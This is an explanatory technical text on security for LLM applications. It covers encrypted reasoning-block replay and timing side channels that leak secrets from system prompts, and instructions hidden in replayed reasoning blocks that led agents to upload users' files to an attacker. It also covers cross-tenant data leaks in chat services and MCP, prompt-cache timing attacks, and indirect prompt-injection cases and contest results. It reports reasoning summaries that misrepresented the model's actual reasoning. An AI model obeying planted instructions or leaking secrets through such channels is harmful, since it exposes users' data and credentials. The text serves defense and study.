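Green's second finding doesn't depend on replay. He put a secret in an application's instructions and told the model never to reveal it. He then asked the model to do a short computation if a particular bit of the secret was 0 and a very long one if it was 1, with the same visible answer either way. The model kept the secret out of its answer, but the amount of reasoning depended on the bit.

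The secret was a single byte, or eight bits. Green tested each bit ten times, for a total of 80 trials, and could tell the long cases from the short ones. The difference showed up in the size of the encrypted block, in the number of reasoning tokens that OpenAI reports, and in the model's reply time, which a customer who sees only a chat window can measure.

This attack is slow. At ten trials per bit, recovering a 20-character password stored as 160 bits would take 1,600 requests, so the per-customer message limit that protects the shop's budget also limits this attack. Green called his own test absurd because he made the two computations as different as he could. A subtler request, or a model whose response times vary more, would need more trials.

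Better encryption wouldn't fix the leak. The provider could pad every block to the same length, but the response time and the token count would still differ. Green suggests that a model could check a request before reasoning about it, but concedes that such a check often requires reasoning. The leak gives the shop another reason to keep secrets out of the system field.

Green reported both findings to the companies. OpenAI replied that it couldn't reproduce them, and his scripts reached the company too late. Anthropic told him that it saw no security implications in replays or side channels (indirect signals such as length and timing), but that it might add a warning to its developer documentation. Green thought this decision was mostly fair, since he hadn't shown that anyone could do much harm with a replayed block.

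### Secrets in published agent logs

Three months later, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) built on Green's work in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*. They tested the APIs of all three companies in early July and found that blocks worked across sessions, accounts and, to varying degrees, models. Each of the six Claude models they tested accepted blocks from all the others, except that blocks from Claude Fable 5 worked only with Claude Fable 5. The GPT-5.6 models accepted blocks from all the earlier GPT models in the test, and every Gemini model accepted blocks from every other Gemini model.

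The researchers exploited this to recover the reasoning as readable text. They had no originals to compare it with, so they compared its length with the number of reasoning tokens each API had reported. In a web summary of the paper, Panfilov and colleagues put the median ratio at 1.00 for all three providers, with 82 to 89% of the texts within 5% of the expected length. The matching lengths suggest that little was missing, but they don't show that every word was correct.

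Developers often publish logs of agent sessions so that others can check or repeat their work. The researchers collected 6,708 such logs from GitHub and Hugging Face and recovered 315,320 reasoning blocks from them. Only 0.3% of the blocks contained private information, but because a log has 47 blocks on average, 4.9% of the logs contained at least one such block.

Panfilov and colleagues counted 182 credentials and 367 pieces of personally identifiable information. These totals include benchmark runs, many of which give the model an invented person's details. In real users' sessions, they found 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys, as well as 130 names, 36 postal addresses and 30 personal e-mail addresses. A language model sorted the recovered text into these categories, so some items may be misclassified.

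Of the 704 sensitive items from real users' reasoning, 640 also appeared as readable text in the visible conversation. Removing the encrypted blocks would have protected only the other 64. Encryption made the problem worse mainly for developers who had cleaned the visible text, because they couldn't see what remained in the encrypted blocks.

Asking an agent to remove the secrets from a project before publication can itself cause a leak, because the model may list them in its reasoning. In one log, a GPT-5.2 Codex agent restated the API keys it was supposed to delete. In other cases, the model may have drawn personal details from its memory of earlier conversations rather than from anything the user typed in the current one.

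A summary of the reasoning doesn't help the developer check a block. According to the web summary, the recovered text was about five times as long as the summaries the provider displayed. The researchers also found that some summaries misrepresented the reasoning. For one mathematics problem, the summary described an orderly calculation, but the recovered text stated the answer before any calculation.

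The sample contains only logs that someone chose to publish. The researchers assume that private logs hold more sensitive data, but they didn't measure this. The assumption is plausible because people are less careful with files they don't intend to share.

### Instructions hidden inside a block

An attacker can also use a replayed block to influence someone else's session. The attacker has a model reason about an instruction, puts the resulting block in a session log and publishes the log. A developer who wants to avoid repeating hours of work downloads the log and continues the session. Neither the developer nor a filter can read the instruction, as they could in an ordinary prompt injection, and the model may treat it as its own conclusion.

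Panfilov and colleagues demonstrated this twice. First, they took a block from OpenAI's o4-mini that contained an instruction to upload copies of PowerPoint files to an outside address, inserted it into a session with GPT-5.6 Sol, and asked for a script that adds a closing slide. The script added the slide and uploaded the presentation. Second, they planted a block from Claude Haiku 4.5 near the end of a long research log. When Claude Opus 4.7 continued the work, it kept notes on its research methods and uploaded them to the attacker's server after every change.

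The researchers reported no success rates for these attacks, so it is unclear how often they would work. The victim must also continue a session from an untrusted source. Even though the instruction is invisible, its effects can be seen. The upload command was in the script that the user received, and a permission check on network access could have stopped the second attack without anyone finding the block.

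### Binding a block to its context

The providers' encryption protected the content of a block, but it didn't tie the block to the conversation it came from. Authenticated encryption with associated data can do both. It encrypts a text and adds a tag that reveals any alteration, as the MAC on a signed history does. The tag also covers some further values, the associated data, which the server does not have to encrypt. For a reasoning block, the provider could compute

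```
c = Enc_k(nonce, reasoning; account, conversation, model, h)
h = Hash(system instructions, tool definitions, preceding turns)
```

Here c is the encrypted block, k is the provider's secret key, and the nonce is a value that the server uses only once with that key. The server encrypts the reasoning, which stands before the semicolon, and authenticates the values after it. When a client sends the block back, the server proceeds as follows:

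1. It identifies the account from the API key and takes the conversation identifier and the model from the request.
2. It computes h again from the instructions, tools and turns that precede the block in this request.
3. It tries to decrypt the block with these values. If any of them differs from the original, the tag doesn't match and the server gets no text.

The server must take the values from the current request, not from a label on the block itself. A thief copies the label along with the block, so the label's values would always match.

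| Value bound to the block | Replay it blocks | Replay that still works |
|---|---|---|
| None | None, although the server detects alterations | Any unaltered block, anywhere |
| Account | A block from another customer's published log | The account's own blocks in any of its conversations |
| Conversation | A block from a conversation with another identifier | A block in the wrong place in the same conversation, or anywhere if the client can reuse the old identifier |
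| Model | A block sent to a different model | A block sent to the same model in another conversation |
| Hash of preceding turns | A block placed after an invented or edited history | A complete, unchanged conversation sent again |

The conversation identifier is a weak check because a stateless API has no record of which conversation a request belongs to and has to accept the identifier the client sends. A client that copies both the block and its identifier therefore passes. The hash of the preceding turns doesn't have this weakness, because the server computes it from the text the model is about to read.

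All the shop's customers share one provider account, so binding a block to that account doesn't stop one customer from using a block from another's conversation. The shop's server has to prevent that by storing the blocks itself and never accepting them from a browser.

Even with all four values, someone can resend a whole conversation from the account that produced it. The model must then read the reasoning again and might reveal it. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that encrypted reasoning can only be "semi-hidden". Providers therefore also train models to refuse requests to reveal their reasoning.

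### What separate keys add

A separate key for each account limits the damage from mistakes, though it prevents no additional replays if the server already checks the account. If a programmer forgets that check in one part of the system, a server that chooses the key by caller still can't decrypt another customer's block. If one key leaks, only that customer's blocks become readable.

The provider can also delete a single customer's key, which makes every copy of that customer's blocks unreadable, including those in published logs. This would suit customers with zero data retention. Deleting the key doesn't work if the server can derive it again from a master key and the account number. To prevent that, the provider would need to derive each key partly from a random value stored for that account, and delete that value as well.

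Separate keys also make it less likely that a nonce repeats under the same key. In the most common methods of this kind, two texts encrypted with the same key and nonce can reveal information about each other. Green found what looked like 12-byte nonces in Anthropic's blocks and thought they were probably a bit too short. If a provider encrypted ten trillion blocks under one key with random 12-byte nonces, the chance that at least two shared a nonce would be about 1 in 1,600. Spreading the same blocks over a million keys would reduce the chance of a repeat under any of them to about 1 in 1.6 billion.

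### Branches, model changes and many servers

The main argument for portable blocks is that legitimate programs also change earlier turns. If the customer corrects her third message and continues from there, the blocks before it still follow the same turns, so a hash of the preceding turns remains valid for them. The server drops the later blocks along with their turns. A new conversation identifier for the branch would invalidate the early blocks too, so the branch would have to keep the old identifier.

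Summaries are harder, because every block after the summarised turns follows a changed history and fails the check. Panfilov and colleagues propose a looser link, in which the associated data of each block contains

```
τ_(n+1) = H(user_id, session_id, H(τ_n, salt_2), salt_1)
```

H is a hash function, τ_n is the reasoning in the previous block, and the salts are extra values mixed into the hashes. Each block then depends on the user, the session and the block before it. An attacker can't use a single block copied from a log, but one who has the whole session can still replay it in order. To let a client remove old blocks, the researchers suggest that the provider keep the root of a Merkle tree, a single hash that summarises many others, and use it to confirm that a remaining block belonged to the session.

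That root is only a few dozen bytes, but the provider now has to store one for each session. Another of their proposals, that the server never accept the same block twice, would require much more storage. With a stateless API, an ordinary client resends the block from its first turn with every later request. The server could distinguish this from an attack only by keeping a record of each conversation, which the design was meant to avoid.

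The provider needs a list of which models can read reasoning from which others, because requiring an exact match would discard the reasoning whenever an application switched models. Anthropic mostly lets reasoning move to a more capable model but not back. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 can read blocks from Claude Opus 5.5, but only Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 can read blocks from Fable 5.2. If an application switches from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5 to save money, the conversation continues without the earlier reasoning.

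Binding still works when a conversation moves between servers, because any server with the key can recompute the associated data from the request without contacting the server that produced the block. The provider has to distribute the keys, which is easier with one key than with many. Binding blocks to an account is a problem for customers who reach a model through several cloud platforms, because they may have a separate account on each.

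A provider could avoid these complications by storing the reasoning itself and giving the client only a random identifier, though that requires more storage and doesn't suit customers who want nothing retained. It could also delete the reasoning after every turn. The shop's assistant would lose little without its reasoning about the customer's previous question, but a coding agent that has worked on one problem for hours might have to repeat much of its work.

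### What the providers changed

After Panfilov and colleagues reported their findings, all three providers acknowledged the report, and the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks. Their web summary says that providers have tightened their checks, for example by including a hash of session data so that a block works only in its own conversation and with its own model. Anthropic's documentation describes something less uniform. It has added two separate checks, and they don't cover the same models:

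| Claude model | Checks the preceding turns | Limits blocks to the same or a linked account |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | For all accounts | Yes |
| Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | For accounts created since 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 | For accounts created since 31 August 2026 | No |

An older account that uses Opus 5.5 therefore gets neither check, although the limits on which models can read a block still apply. Anthropic started with new accounts because that is where it sees the most abuse by people who collect reasoning to train other models. This choice makes sense for protecting the reasoning of Anthropic's models, but it does less for a developer with an older account who continues a stranger's session, since that developer is the victim, not the abuser.

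The account limit benefits customers more directly because, according to Anthropic, it helps keep the reasoning in a shared or leaked log private. It also stops people from moving collected logs to a new account after Anthropic bans their old one. Accounts in the same parent organisation are linked automatically, so a company can still move a conversation between its own accounts.

The API also responds differently when each check fails. If a block comes from an unlinked account, the API removes it and answers without it. If the preceding turns have changed, the API returns an error by default, but developers can choose to have the affected blocks removed instead. Removal is safe because any hidden instruction disappears with the block, but the model may have to work through the problem again. Anthropic recommends this option only until developers have adapted their software, for example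 by using Anthropic's own summaries or its new method for changing tool definitions during a conversation.

### Logs that are already public

The providers' fixes don't undo earlier leaks. Green described the replays publicly in May, and they still worked in July, so anyone who had downloaded a log by then could have recovered its contents. Developers should treat everything the agent could read during a published session as disclosed. They should replace every credential in it, including any that don't appear in the visible text, and tell the people whose personal data was exposed.

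They should then replace the log with a copy that contains no reasoning blocks. That means removing the `signature` and `encrypted_content` fields, Google's thought signatures and the `data` field of redacted blocks. They should check the visible text just as carefully, since it contained 640 of the 704 items in the study. Deleting a file from the current version on GitHub isn't enough, because the project's history and other people's copies still contain it.

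Some developers may not know that they have encrypted reasoning blocks. *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, a blog post, reports that Claude Code saves every session to disk, and that its author found a 600-character signature there instead of the readable reasoning he expected. A developer who adds a whole project folder to a public repository may accidentally publish these session files.

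An ordinary script run outside the session should do the cleaning, so that the secrets don't end up in a new reasoning block. The cleaned copy is fine for reading but may not work for resuming the session. Gemini 3, for example, rejects a function-calling history without its signatures. Developers who need to resume a session can keep the original in private storage. Anyone who continues someone else's session should remove its reasoning blocks first, though the model will then have to redo some of the work.

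Panfilov and colleagues recommend that providers make old blocks unreadable by retiring the keys that encrypted them, although this would also interrupt customers' paused work. They suggest a transition period in which customers can have their stored blocks re-encrypted under the new rules once the provider confirms that they own the original session.

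## Conversations, caches and memory kept on the server

If the shop keeps its customers' conversations in its own database, nobody can forge an employee's approval by editing turns in a browser. But one database then holds everyone's conversations, and the same servers answer every customer. A customer may be able to open another customer's record by putting its ID in a request. A bug may send her someone else's data when she asks for her own. She may also learn something about other people's messages from how quickly the server replies.

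### An identifier is not a permission

Users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, can edit a prompt to generate a new text or image. Sandeep Hodkasia, founder of the security-testing firm AppSecure, watched his browser's network traffic while he did this. Meta's servers assigned a number to the edited prompt and its answer, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. When he changed the number, the servers returned someone else's prompt and answer. Malwarebytes' *Meta AI chatbot bug could have allowed anyone to see private conversations* notes that these were private conversations, not ones that users had shared in the app's public feed.

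Hodkasia reported the flaw on 26 December 2024, and Meta fixed it on 24 January 2025. Meta paid him $10,000 and found no evidence of malicious use, according to *Meta fixes bug that could leak users’ AI prompts and generated content* (Dissent, 2025).

Hodkasia was logged in, so Meta's servers could identify him. They didn't check whether he was allowed to see the messages he requested, as Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta fixes bug that leaked AI chats* explains. Developers call this check object-level authorisation. The server confirms that the user may perform the requested action on each record named in the request.

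In the shop's database, the difference is one line:

```
Unsafe:  SELECT * FROM conversations
         WHERE id = :requested_id

Safe:    SELECT * FROM conversations
         WHERE id = :requested_id
           AND customer_id = :logged_in_customer
```

The server must take the last value from the customer's login, not from the request. If no row matches, the server should answer "not found", whether the conversation belongs to someone else or doesn't exist. Otherwise a customer could use the replies to find out which identifiers are in use.

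The extra comparison takes almost no computation, but developers have to remember it in every function that reads or writes a conversation, including those that open, continue, rename, export or delete it. Requests that identify two records need particular care. If the server checks only that a customer owns the conversation, she can send her own conversation's identifier with the number of a message from someone else's, and the request will pass.

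Many databases can apply an owner rule to every query on a table, even in functions where the developer forgot to check ownership. The shop's software must then specify which customer each query is for. If it reuses a database connection without updating that setting, the database will return the previous customer's rows. Employees who approve refunds also need to read other people's conversations, so the shop must record which employees may read which ones.

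Some assistants have a long-term memory, a store of facts about a user that they search in later conversations, usually by looking for notes close in meaning to the query. If the search covers all customers, the best match for "my delivery address" may be another customer's address. The server should therefore select the customer's own notes before it searches. If it picks the ten best matches first and then removes other people's notes, nothing leaks, but the customer may get none of their own. Checking who owns a note doesn't show that it is true, and outside text can plant false notes in a customer's own memory.

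### The arithmetic of guessing

Developers sometimes rely on long random identifiers instead of owner checks. The table shows how long an attacker needs to find one valid identifier at 1,000 guesses a second. The third row is for the case where a billion records exist.

| Identifier | Guesses needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential number | Usually 1, the number before the attacker's own | Less than a second |
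| Reused identifier, on a list of 10,000 that the attacker recorded | At most 10,000 | 10 seconds |
| 128 random bits | About 3.4 × 10²⁹ on average | About 11 quintillion years |
| 128 random bits, copied from a chat log | 1 | Less than a second |

The last row shows why a random identifier can't replace the owner check. Identifiers end up in web addresses, server logs and screenshots, and a conversation may stay in the database for years after someone has copied its identifier. A random identifier is still useful as a second protection, because it makes a forgotten owner check much harder to exploit.

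An identifier can also be long without being random. A 64-bit number has about 18 quintillion possible values, but if the server only ever issues the same few thousand, an attacker only has to try those.

### False replies through a hijacked session

The second row of the table describes a flaw in oatpp-mcp, a library for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic developed this open standard in 2024 to connect AI applications with tools and data. An MCP server offers the tools, and an MCP client in the AI application calls them for the model. For example, the shop could use MCP to give its assistant access to a parcel-tracking service.

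In an older version of the protocol, the client opens a long-lived connection and receives an address that contains a session identifier. The client sends its requests to that address, and the server uses the identifier to choose which open connection to send the answers over. Anyone who knows the identifier can therefore send requests in the client's name, and the answers go to the client.

JFrog's *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025) reports that oatpp-mcp used the memory address of a session's data as the session's identifier. When a session ends, many systems reuse that address for a later one. An attacker could therefore open and close many sessions, record their identifiers and wait for other people's clients to receive them.

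The attacker could then send requests with a known identifier, so that the server delivered the results to the victim's client. A well-written client would discard responses that match none of its requests. But many clients number their requests 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the attacker can send many messages with low numbers until one matches. JFrog, a software-security company, demonstrated this with Claude and a test server that returned the names of Python packages. When the user asked for an image-processing package, Claude presented the one the attacker had chosen and dropped the genuine answer.

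The attacker doesn't see the victim's data in this case, because all the answers go to the victim. The attack works only if the attacker can reach the server over the network, and the server uses the older kind of connection and has a tool that can return suitable text, like the one on JFrog's test server. JFrog rated the flaw as medium (6.8 out of 10) and offered no mitigation in its advisory, *JFSA-2025-001494691* (2025). On the day of publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no exploitation, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-6515* (2025).

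JFrog recommends at least 128 random bits for session identifiers, along with unpredictable message numbers from the client. Random identifiers would have stopped the guessing, but a leaked one would still have worked. A server that requires login can also check that each request comes from the user who opened the session. Alexander (2026) notes in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* that the official Python library for MCP omitted this check. Its session manager looked only at the session identifier, so any logged-in user who obtained one could take over the session.

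### Handles instead of sessions

Alexander proposed removing sessions from MCP, mainly because nobody could say how long one lasted. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while many desktop programs kept one open until the user closed the program. If a server tied a shopping basket to the session, the basket could disappear between two calls, or several conversations could share it. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the same hazard, in which instructions from one conversation influence another through a shared server.

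The revision of 28 July 2026 adopted the proposal. It removed sessions and the `Mcp-Session-Id` header that carried their identifiers, according to its list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that needs to remember something between calls now creates a handle, such as `bsk_a1b2c3` for a basket, and returns it in a tool's result. The model includes the handle in later calls as an ordinary argument.

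This ends session hijacking in the new version, but an attacker can steal or guess a handle instead. Handles are also easier to find than session identifiers, because they appear in the conversation. Alexander expects them to end up in chat logs, copied text and the instructions that one agent gives another. The protocol's current rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, cover this case:

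- A server with access control must verify every request and must not treat possession of a handle as proof of identity.
- It should generate handles randomly and can let them expire.
- It should tie each handle to a user, for example by storing the basket under the user's ID and the handle together. It should take the user's ID from the verified login.

Only the first rule is mandatory. A server could follow it and still repeat Meta's mistake by verifying that a user is logged in and then opening someone else's basket for them. The owner check in the third rule would prevent that, but the protocol only recommends it. The protocol can't enforce the check because it treats a handle as just a piece of text. The security company Akamai says the new version leaves developers to build these security boundaries themselves.

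Some MCP servers have no login, so they can't check who owns an identifier. For these servers, Alexander recommends identifiers with at least 128 random bits and a limited lifetime. One of his examples, the common format UUIDv4, has 122 random bits, which divides the 11 quintillion years in the table by 64 but makes no practical difference. The protocol's developers also dropped a function for listing background tasks because a server couldn't safely limit the list without sessions, according to Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026).

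The new version also gives some state to the client. If a tool needs a confirmation, such as "Delete 3 files?", the server can return the question with a value called `requestState`. The client sends this value back with the answer, so any server can continue the task. In the release candidate's example, the value is a list of file names in an encoding that anyone can read and rewrite. If such a value recorded that an employee had approved a refund, the shop would have to sign it, as it would a conversation history stored in a browser.

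Sessions will remain in use for some time. The new version has no transition period for them, so servers that depend on sessions have to stay on an earlier version until their developers rewrite them. Newer clients can still connect to these servers. Relatively few servers may need much work. In a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP servers, 90% did not refer to a session identifier in their own code, and 2.5% stored application data under one. A language model classified the programs, so these shares are approximate.

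### How ChatGPT showed users other people's data

An owner check examines what a user asks for, but on 20 March 2023 some ChatGPT users asked for their own data and received someone else's. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the error to the software that connected its servers to Redis, a fast database. OpenAI kept copies of user information in Redis to avoid querying its main database for every request.

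Opening a new connection to Redis for each request would be slow, so the servers shared a pool of open ones. Each connection worked like two queues, with requests going in and replies coming out in the same order. With two users, Anna and Ben, the failure went like this:

1. The server takes a connection from the pool and sends a request for Anna's data.
2. The server cancels Anna's request before it has read the reply.
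3. The connection goes back to the pool with Anna's reply still waiting in it.
4. The server uses the same connection to request Ben's data. It reads the first reply in the queue, which is Anna's.
5. If Anna's reply is a different type of data from what the server expected, Ben gets an error message. If the type matches, the server treats the data as Ben's and shows it to him.

The fault in the software library existed before the leak, but it could do harm only when requests were cancelled. At 1 a.m. Pacific time that day, OpenAI made a server change that accidentally caused many more cancellations.

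Some users saw titles from another person's chat history, and may have seen the first message of that person's new conversation. OpenAI later found that the fault may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window. These included names, e-mail and payment addresses, card expiry dates and the last four card digits. Some confirmation e-mails showing a customer's card type and last four digits went to other people. OpenAI believed that very few users' data had reached someone else, because the recipient had to open such an e-mail or a particular account page during those hours.

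OpenAI had the library repaired and also added a check that data from Redis matches the user who requested it, which catches a wrong reply whatever the cause. The server has to store the owner's ID in each record and compare it with the requesting user's after every read, which takes a few bytes and very little time. The server could also close a connection whenever it cancels a request halfway through, but having to open a new one could slow the service down just when many requests are failing.

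### Replies with the same number

A similar fault in MCP's official TypeScript library became public in February 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) rates its severity as high (7.1) and lists versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 as affected.

In the library, an object called a transport receives requests, sends back replies and records which client's connection each request number belongs to. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-25536* explains that client programs number their requests with a counter, so two clients can easily use the same number. If a server uses one transport for both, the reply to one client's request can go to the other. MCP permits the clients to use the same number, because it requires a number to be unique only among one sender's requests. A server can avoid the mix-up by creating a new transport for each request, though this takes a little more memory and time.

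The fault was most common in servers that developers had set up as stateless. Even a stateless server has to keep a record of where to send replies to requests in progress, so MCP's move to a stateless design doesn't remove this kind of risk. The published records describe a flaw in the code, so they are weaker evidence of harm than OpenAI's report that data reached the wrong people.

### What response times reveal about a cache

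Before a model writes its first word, it has to process the whole context. For each text token it computes intermediate values, which in most chat models depend only on that token and the ones before it. A server can therefore store the values from one request and reuse them for the shared beginning of later requests that start with the same text, which is called prefix caching or prompt caching. Every request from the shop's assistant starts with the same system instructions and tool definitions, so caching saves considerable computation.

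When the beginning of a text is already cached, the model gives the same answer but starts it sooner. If all of a provider's customers share one cache, an attacker can send a text and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that someone else recently sent a text with the same beginning.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for this in September and October 2024. They used prompts of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else would have sent. One account sent a prompt up to 25 times so that the provider would store it. A second account in a different organisation then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and measured the time to the first token. They collected 250 of these times and compared them with 250 for entirely new prompts. They counted a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests.

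The researchers found caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI this applied only to an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for searching. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared a cache only within each customer's organisation, as both companies had documented. After the researchers reported their results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper appeared.

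The test can miss a cache. DeepSeek's API reported that it had reused stored text, but the researchers detected no difference in its response times. The results are also two years old, so they don't show which providers share caches today.

An attacker learns little from one fast reply, because they must already have guessed the beginning of the other person's text. Gu and colleagues tried to reconstruct unknown prompts one token at a time and failed. One more matching token changed the response time too little, and a single wrong guess ruined every later one. They also couldn't repeat a measurement reliably, because their own first attempt cached the text.

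Standard forms are easier to guess. Suppose a form has a patient's name in the first line, followed by 2,000 tokens of fixed text. An attacker who knows the form only has to try different names, because the match continues past the first line and through the rest of the form only if the name is right. Gu and colleagues consider such templates a more likely target, though they didn't test one.

A cache limited to one organisation is still shared by all the shop's customers, since the provider treats them as a single account. One customer could in principle use it to test guesses about another's messages. The shop can make this harder by not passing the provider's usage figures to the browser. DeepSeek's API, for example, reports how many tokens came from the cache, which is a much more precise sign of a cache hit than response time.

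Gu and colleagues recommend a separate cache for each user. They expect this to add little computation, because different users rarely send the same long text. The shop is an exception, because all its customers' requests include the same instructions and tool definitions. If these take up 3,000 tokens and 1,000 customers write within an hour, the provider can process them once with a shared cache, but would process them 1,000 times, or 3 million tokens in total, with separate caches. The shop's customers could safely share a cache for this fixed part, which contains nobody's data, if each customer had a separate cache for everything after it. A provider could also delay fast replies so that they look like uncached ones. Customers would lose the speed, but the provider would still save computing time.

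### When one user's cached text affects another's answer

A mistake in the cache can also change what a model reads. vLLM is open-source software for running language models on a company's own servers. It compares hashes to find stored text quickly. If two different texts have the same hash (a collision), vLLM may reuse the values stored for the wrong one. The model then answers as if part of its context had been the other text.

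vLLM used the hash function built into the Python programming language. Each calculation began with a value that used to be unpredictable, but from Python 3.12 on it was always the same. According to OSV's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025), an attacker who knew a prompt in use could therefore look for another text with the same hash and send it first. When the victim sent the original prompt, vLLM could reuse the attacker's text.

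The advisory rates the flaw's severity as low, with a score of 2.6. The attacker has to know the victim's prompt, find a collision and get the colliding text into the cache in time. MITRE's *CVE-2025-25183* (2025), the official record, includes an assessment that found no known exploitation.

The advisory estimates that an accidental collision would occur once in a trillion requests for a cache of 50,000 messages with an average length of 300. This is consistent with a 64-bit hash for every 16 tokens, in which case the cache would hold about 940,000 hashes and each request would look up about 19. At that rate, a server that handles 1,000 requests a second would have an accidental collision about once every 32 years. The estimate doesn't apply to an attacker, who can search for a collision in advance.

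Version 0.7.2 fixed the flaw by starting from a new unpredictable value each time vLLM runs, so an attacker can't easily prepare a collision. According to the advisory, a stronger hash such as SHA-256 would give the best protection but take more time and memory. In the example, using 32-byte hashes instead of 8-byte ones would add only about 23 megabytes to the cache. But they take longer to compute, and the server has to compute them for every request.

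The server can also keep customers separate by using a different secret starting value for each customer's hashes. The same text then produces a different hash for each customer, so one customer's request doesn't match another's stored text. This also protects against the timing test, but the server has to store shared text more than once.

### Keeping tenants apart

Software companies can separate their customers' data at several levels, with stronger separation usually costing more.

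| Separation | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Owner check in every query | A developer forgets it in one function | Care in writing and reviewing code |
| Tenant's ID in every cache key | A shared connection delivers the wrong reply | Duplicate copies of shared text |
| Separate database and cache for each tenant | The software connects to the wrong one | More systems to run, update and back up |
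| Separate machines for each tenant | Someone sends a request to the wrong machine | Computers that stand idle when the tenant is quiet |

Owner checks and separate cache keys are a reasonable choice for the shop's customers, because a database for each customer would cost far too much. A hospital that buys a hosted assistant could reasonably ask for its own database, but it would still need owner checks inside that database to keep one patient's data from another patient.

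The 2026 version of MCP requires servers to mark lists of tools as "public" or "private" to show whether shared intermediaries between client and server may cache them. If a server offers managers more tools than other employees but marks the list as public, a gateway could cache a manager's list and send it to everyone. Each tool must therefore check the caller's rights itself, even if only authorized callers should see it in their list.

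Developers can test owner checks with two accounts. One creates a conversation, a file and a saved memory. The other tries to read, change and delete each one through every function of the service. Every attempt should fail, and developers should repeat the test whenever they add a function.

This test wouldn't have found OpenAI's fault, which appeared only when the server cancelled requests at the wrong moment. Finding that kind of fault requires a test that simulates many users at once, each with a unique marker in their data. It cancels some requests at random and checks whether any marker reaches the wrong user. Rare faults take many requests to find. If one response in 100,000 goes to the wrong user, a test of 10,000 requests has only about a 10% chance of finding the fault, while 300,000 requests raise the chance to 95%.

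Timing tests are affordable too. Gu and colleagues paid between $1.69 and $8.44 for each of their largest tests of a chat model, so a company could regularly check whether its provider shares a cache across customers. The company would need a second account in a different organisation, because a test within its own organisation would also detect the caching that providers disclose.

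## Text from third parties, and permission checks on the model's actions

Even if the shop checks every login, stores every conversation itself and keeps each customer's data separate, its assistant will still read text written by strangers. When a customer asks whether a coffee grinder is noisy, the model calls a tool, `read_reviews`, and the shop's server returns other buyers' reviews, any of which may contain an instruction for the model.

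A prompt injection is text in the context that the model treats as an instruction even though the text's author had no authority to give one. Researchers call the injection indirect when the text comes from a source that the software fetched.

### How a stranger's text gets into the context

The earlier protections don't help here because the delivery worked correctly. The customer's login doesn't identify the reviewers, and a signed history includes the reviewer's instruction just as it includes the courier's note.

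Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They found that Bing's chat assistant, which could read the page open in the user's browser, also picked up instructions on that page that the user couldn't see. They expected attackers to use such instructions to steal data, falsify summaries and spread the attack from one mailbox to the next.

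E-mails, shared files, calendar invitations, tool descriptions and encrypted reasoning blocks copied from a stranger's log can all carry a prompt injection, because they end up in the same sequence of tokens as the system instructions.

Even a turn labelled `user` may have been written by someone other than the user. *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an attack that worked because Copilot accepted a question as part of a web address. An attacker could write the question and send the victim a link to Microsoft's own site, and one click on the link submitted the question. Copilot then took further instructions from the attacker's server. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, which didn't affect Microsoft 365 Copilot for enterprise customers.

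Criminals already try such attacks. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports on decoy servers that the cloud-security company Wiz ran. Some attackers tried to make AI agents run commands, and their successful sessions ended with a cryptocurrency miner. Wiz did not capture the prompts, so it inferred the injections from the commands that followed.

Established companies can also write such text. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that in December 2026 Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that sought local data and operating instructions. The prompts were part of its measures against abuse.

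### How often the attacks succeed

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, in which 464 people attacked 13 models for $40,000 in prizes. In each of the 41 scenarios, an agent had already begun a task, and the attacker controlled one piece of outside text in it, such as an e-mail or a code comment. The attacker had to make the model take a particular harmful action and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in its answer to the user. One scenario's goal was to make an e-mail assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary.

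Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers could see the whole conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to cause, so the researchers treat these rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn. Newer models have since replaced most of the 13 models tested.

At a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker needs about 200 attempts on average to find a text that works, but can then reuse it, so the share of conversations harmed could be much higher than 0.5%. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. If the shop's assistant loaded a review containing such a text into 1,000 conversations, the text could affect hundreds of them. The true number would probably be lower, because the attacker couldn't tailor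 the review to each conversation as the contestants did.

*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, found a higher average, with a language model judging 19.6% of attacked runs to be compromised. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate was 8.4%, compared with 1.3% in the contest. The figures don't conflict, because the contest counted every draft an attacker tried and usually required the attack to stay hidden. Claude Haiku 4.5 also completed only 52.6% of its tasks under attack, down from 75.0%, so an injection can spoil the user's work even if the attacker doesn't get what they wanted.

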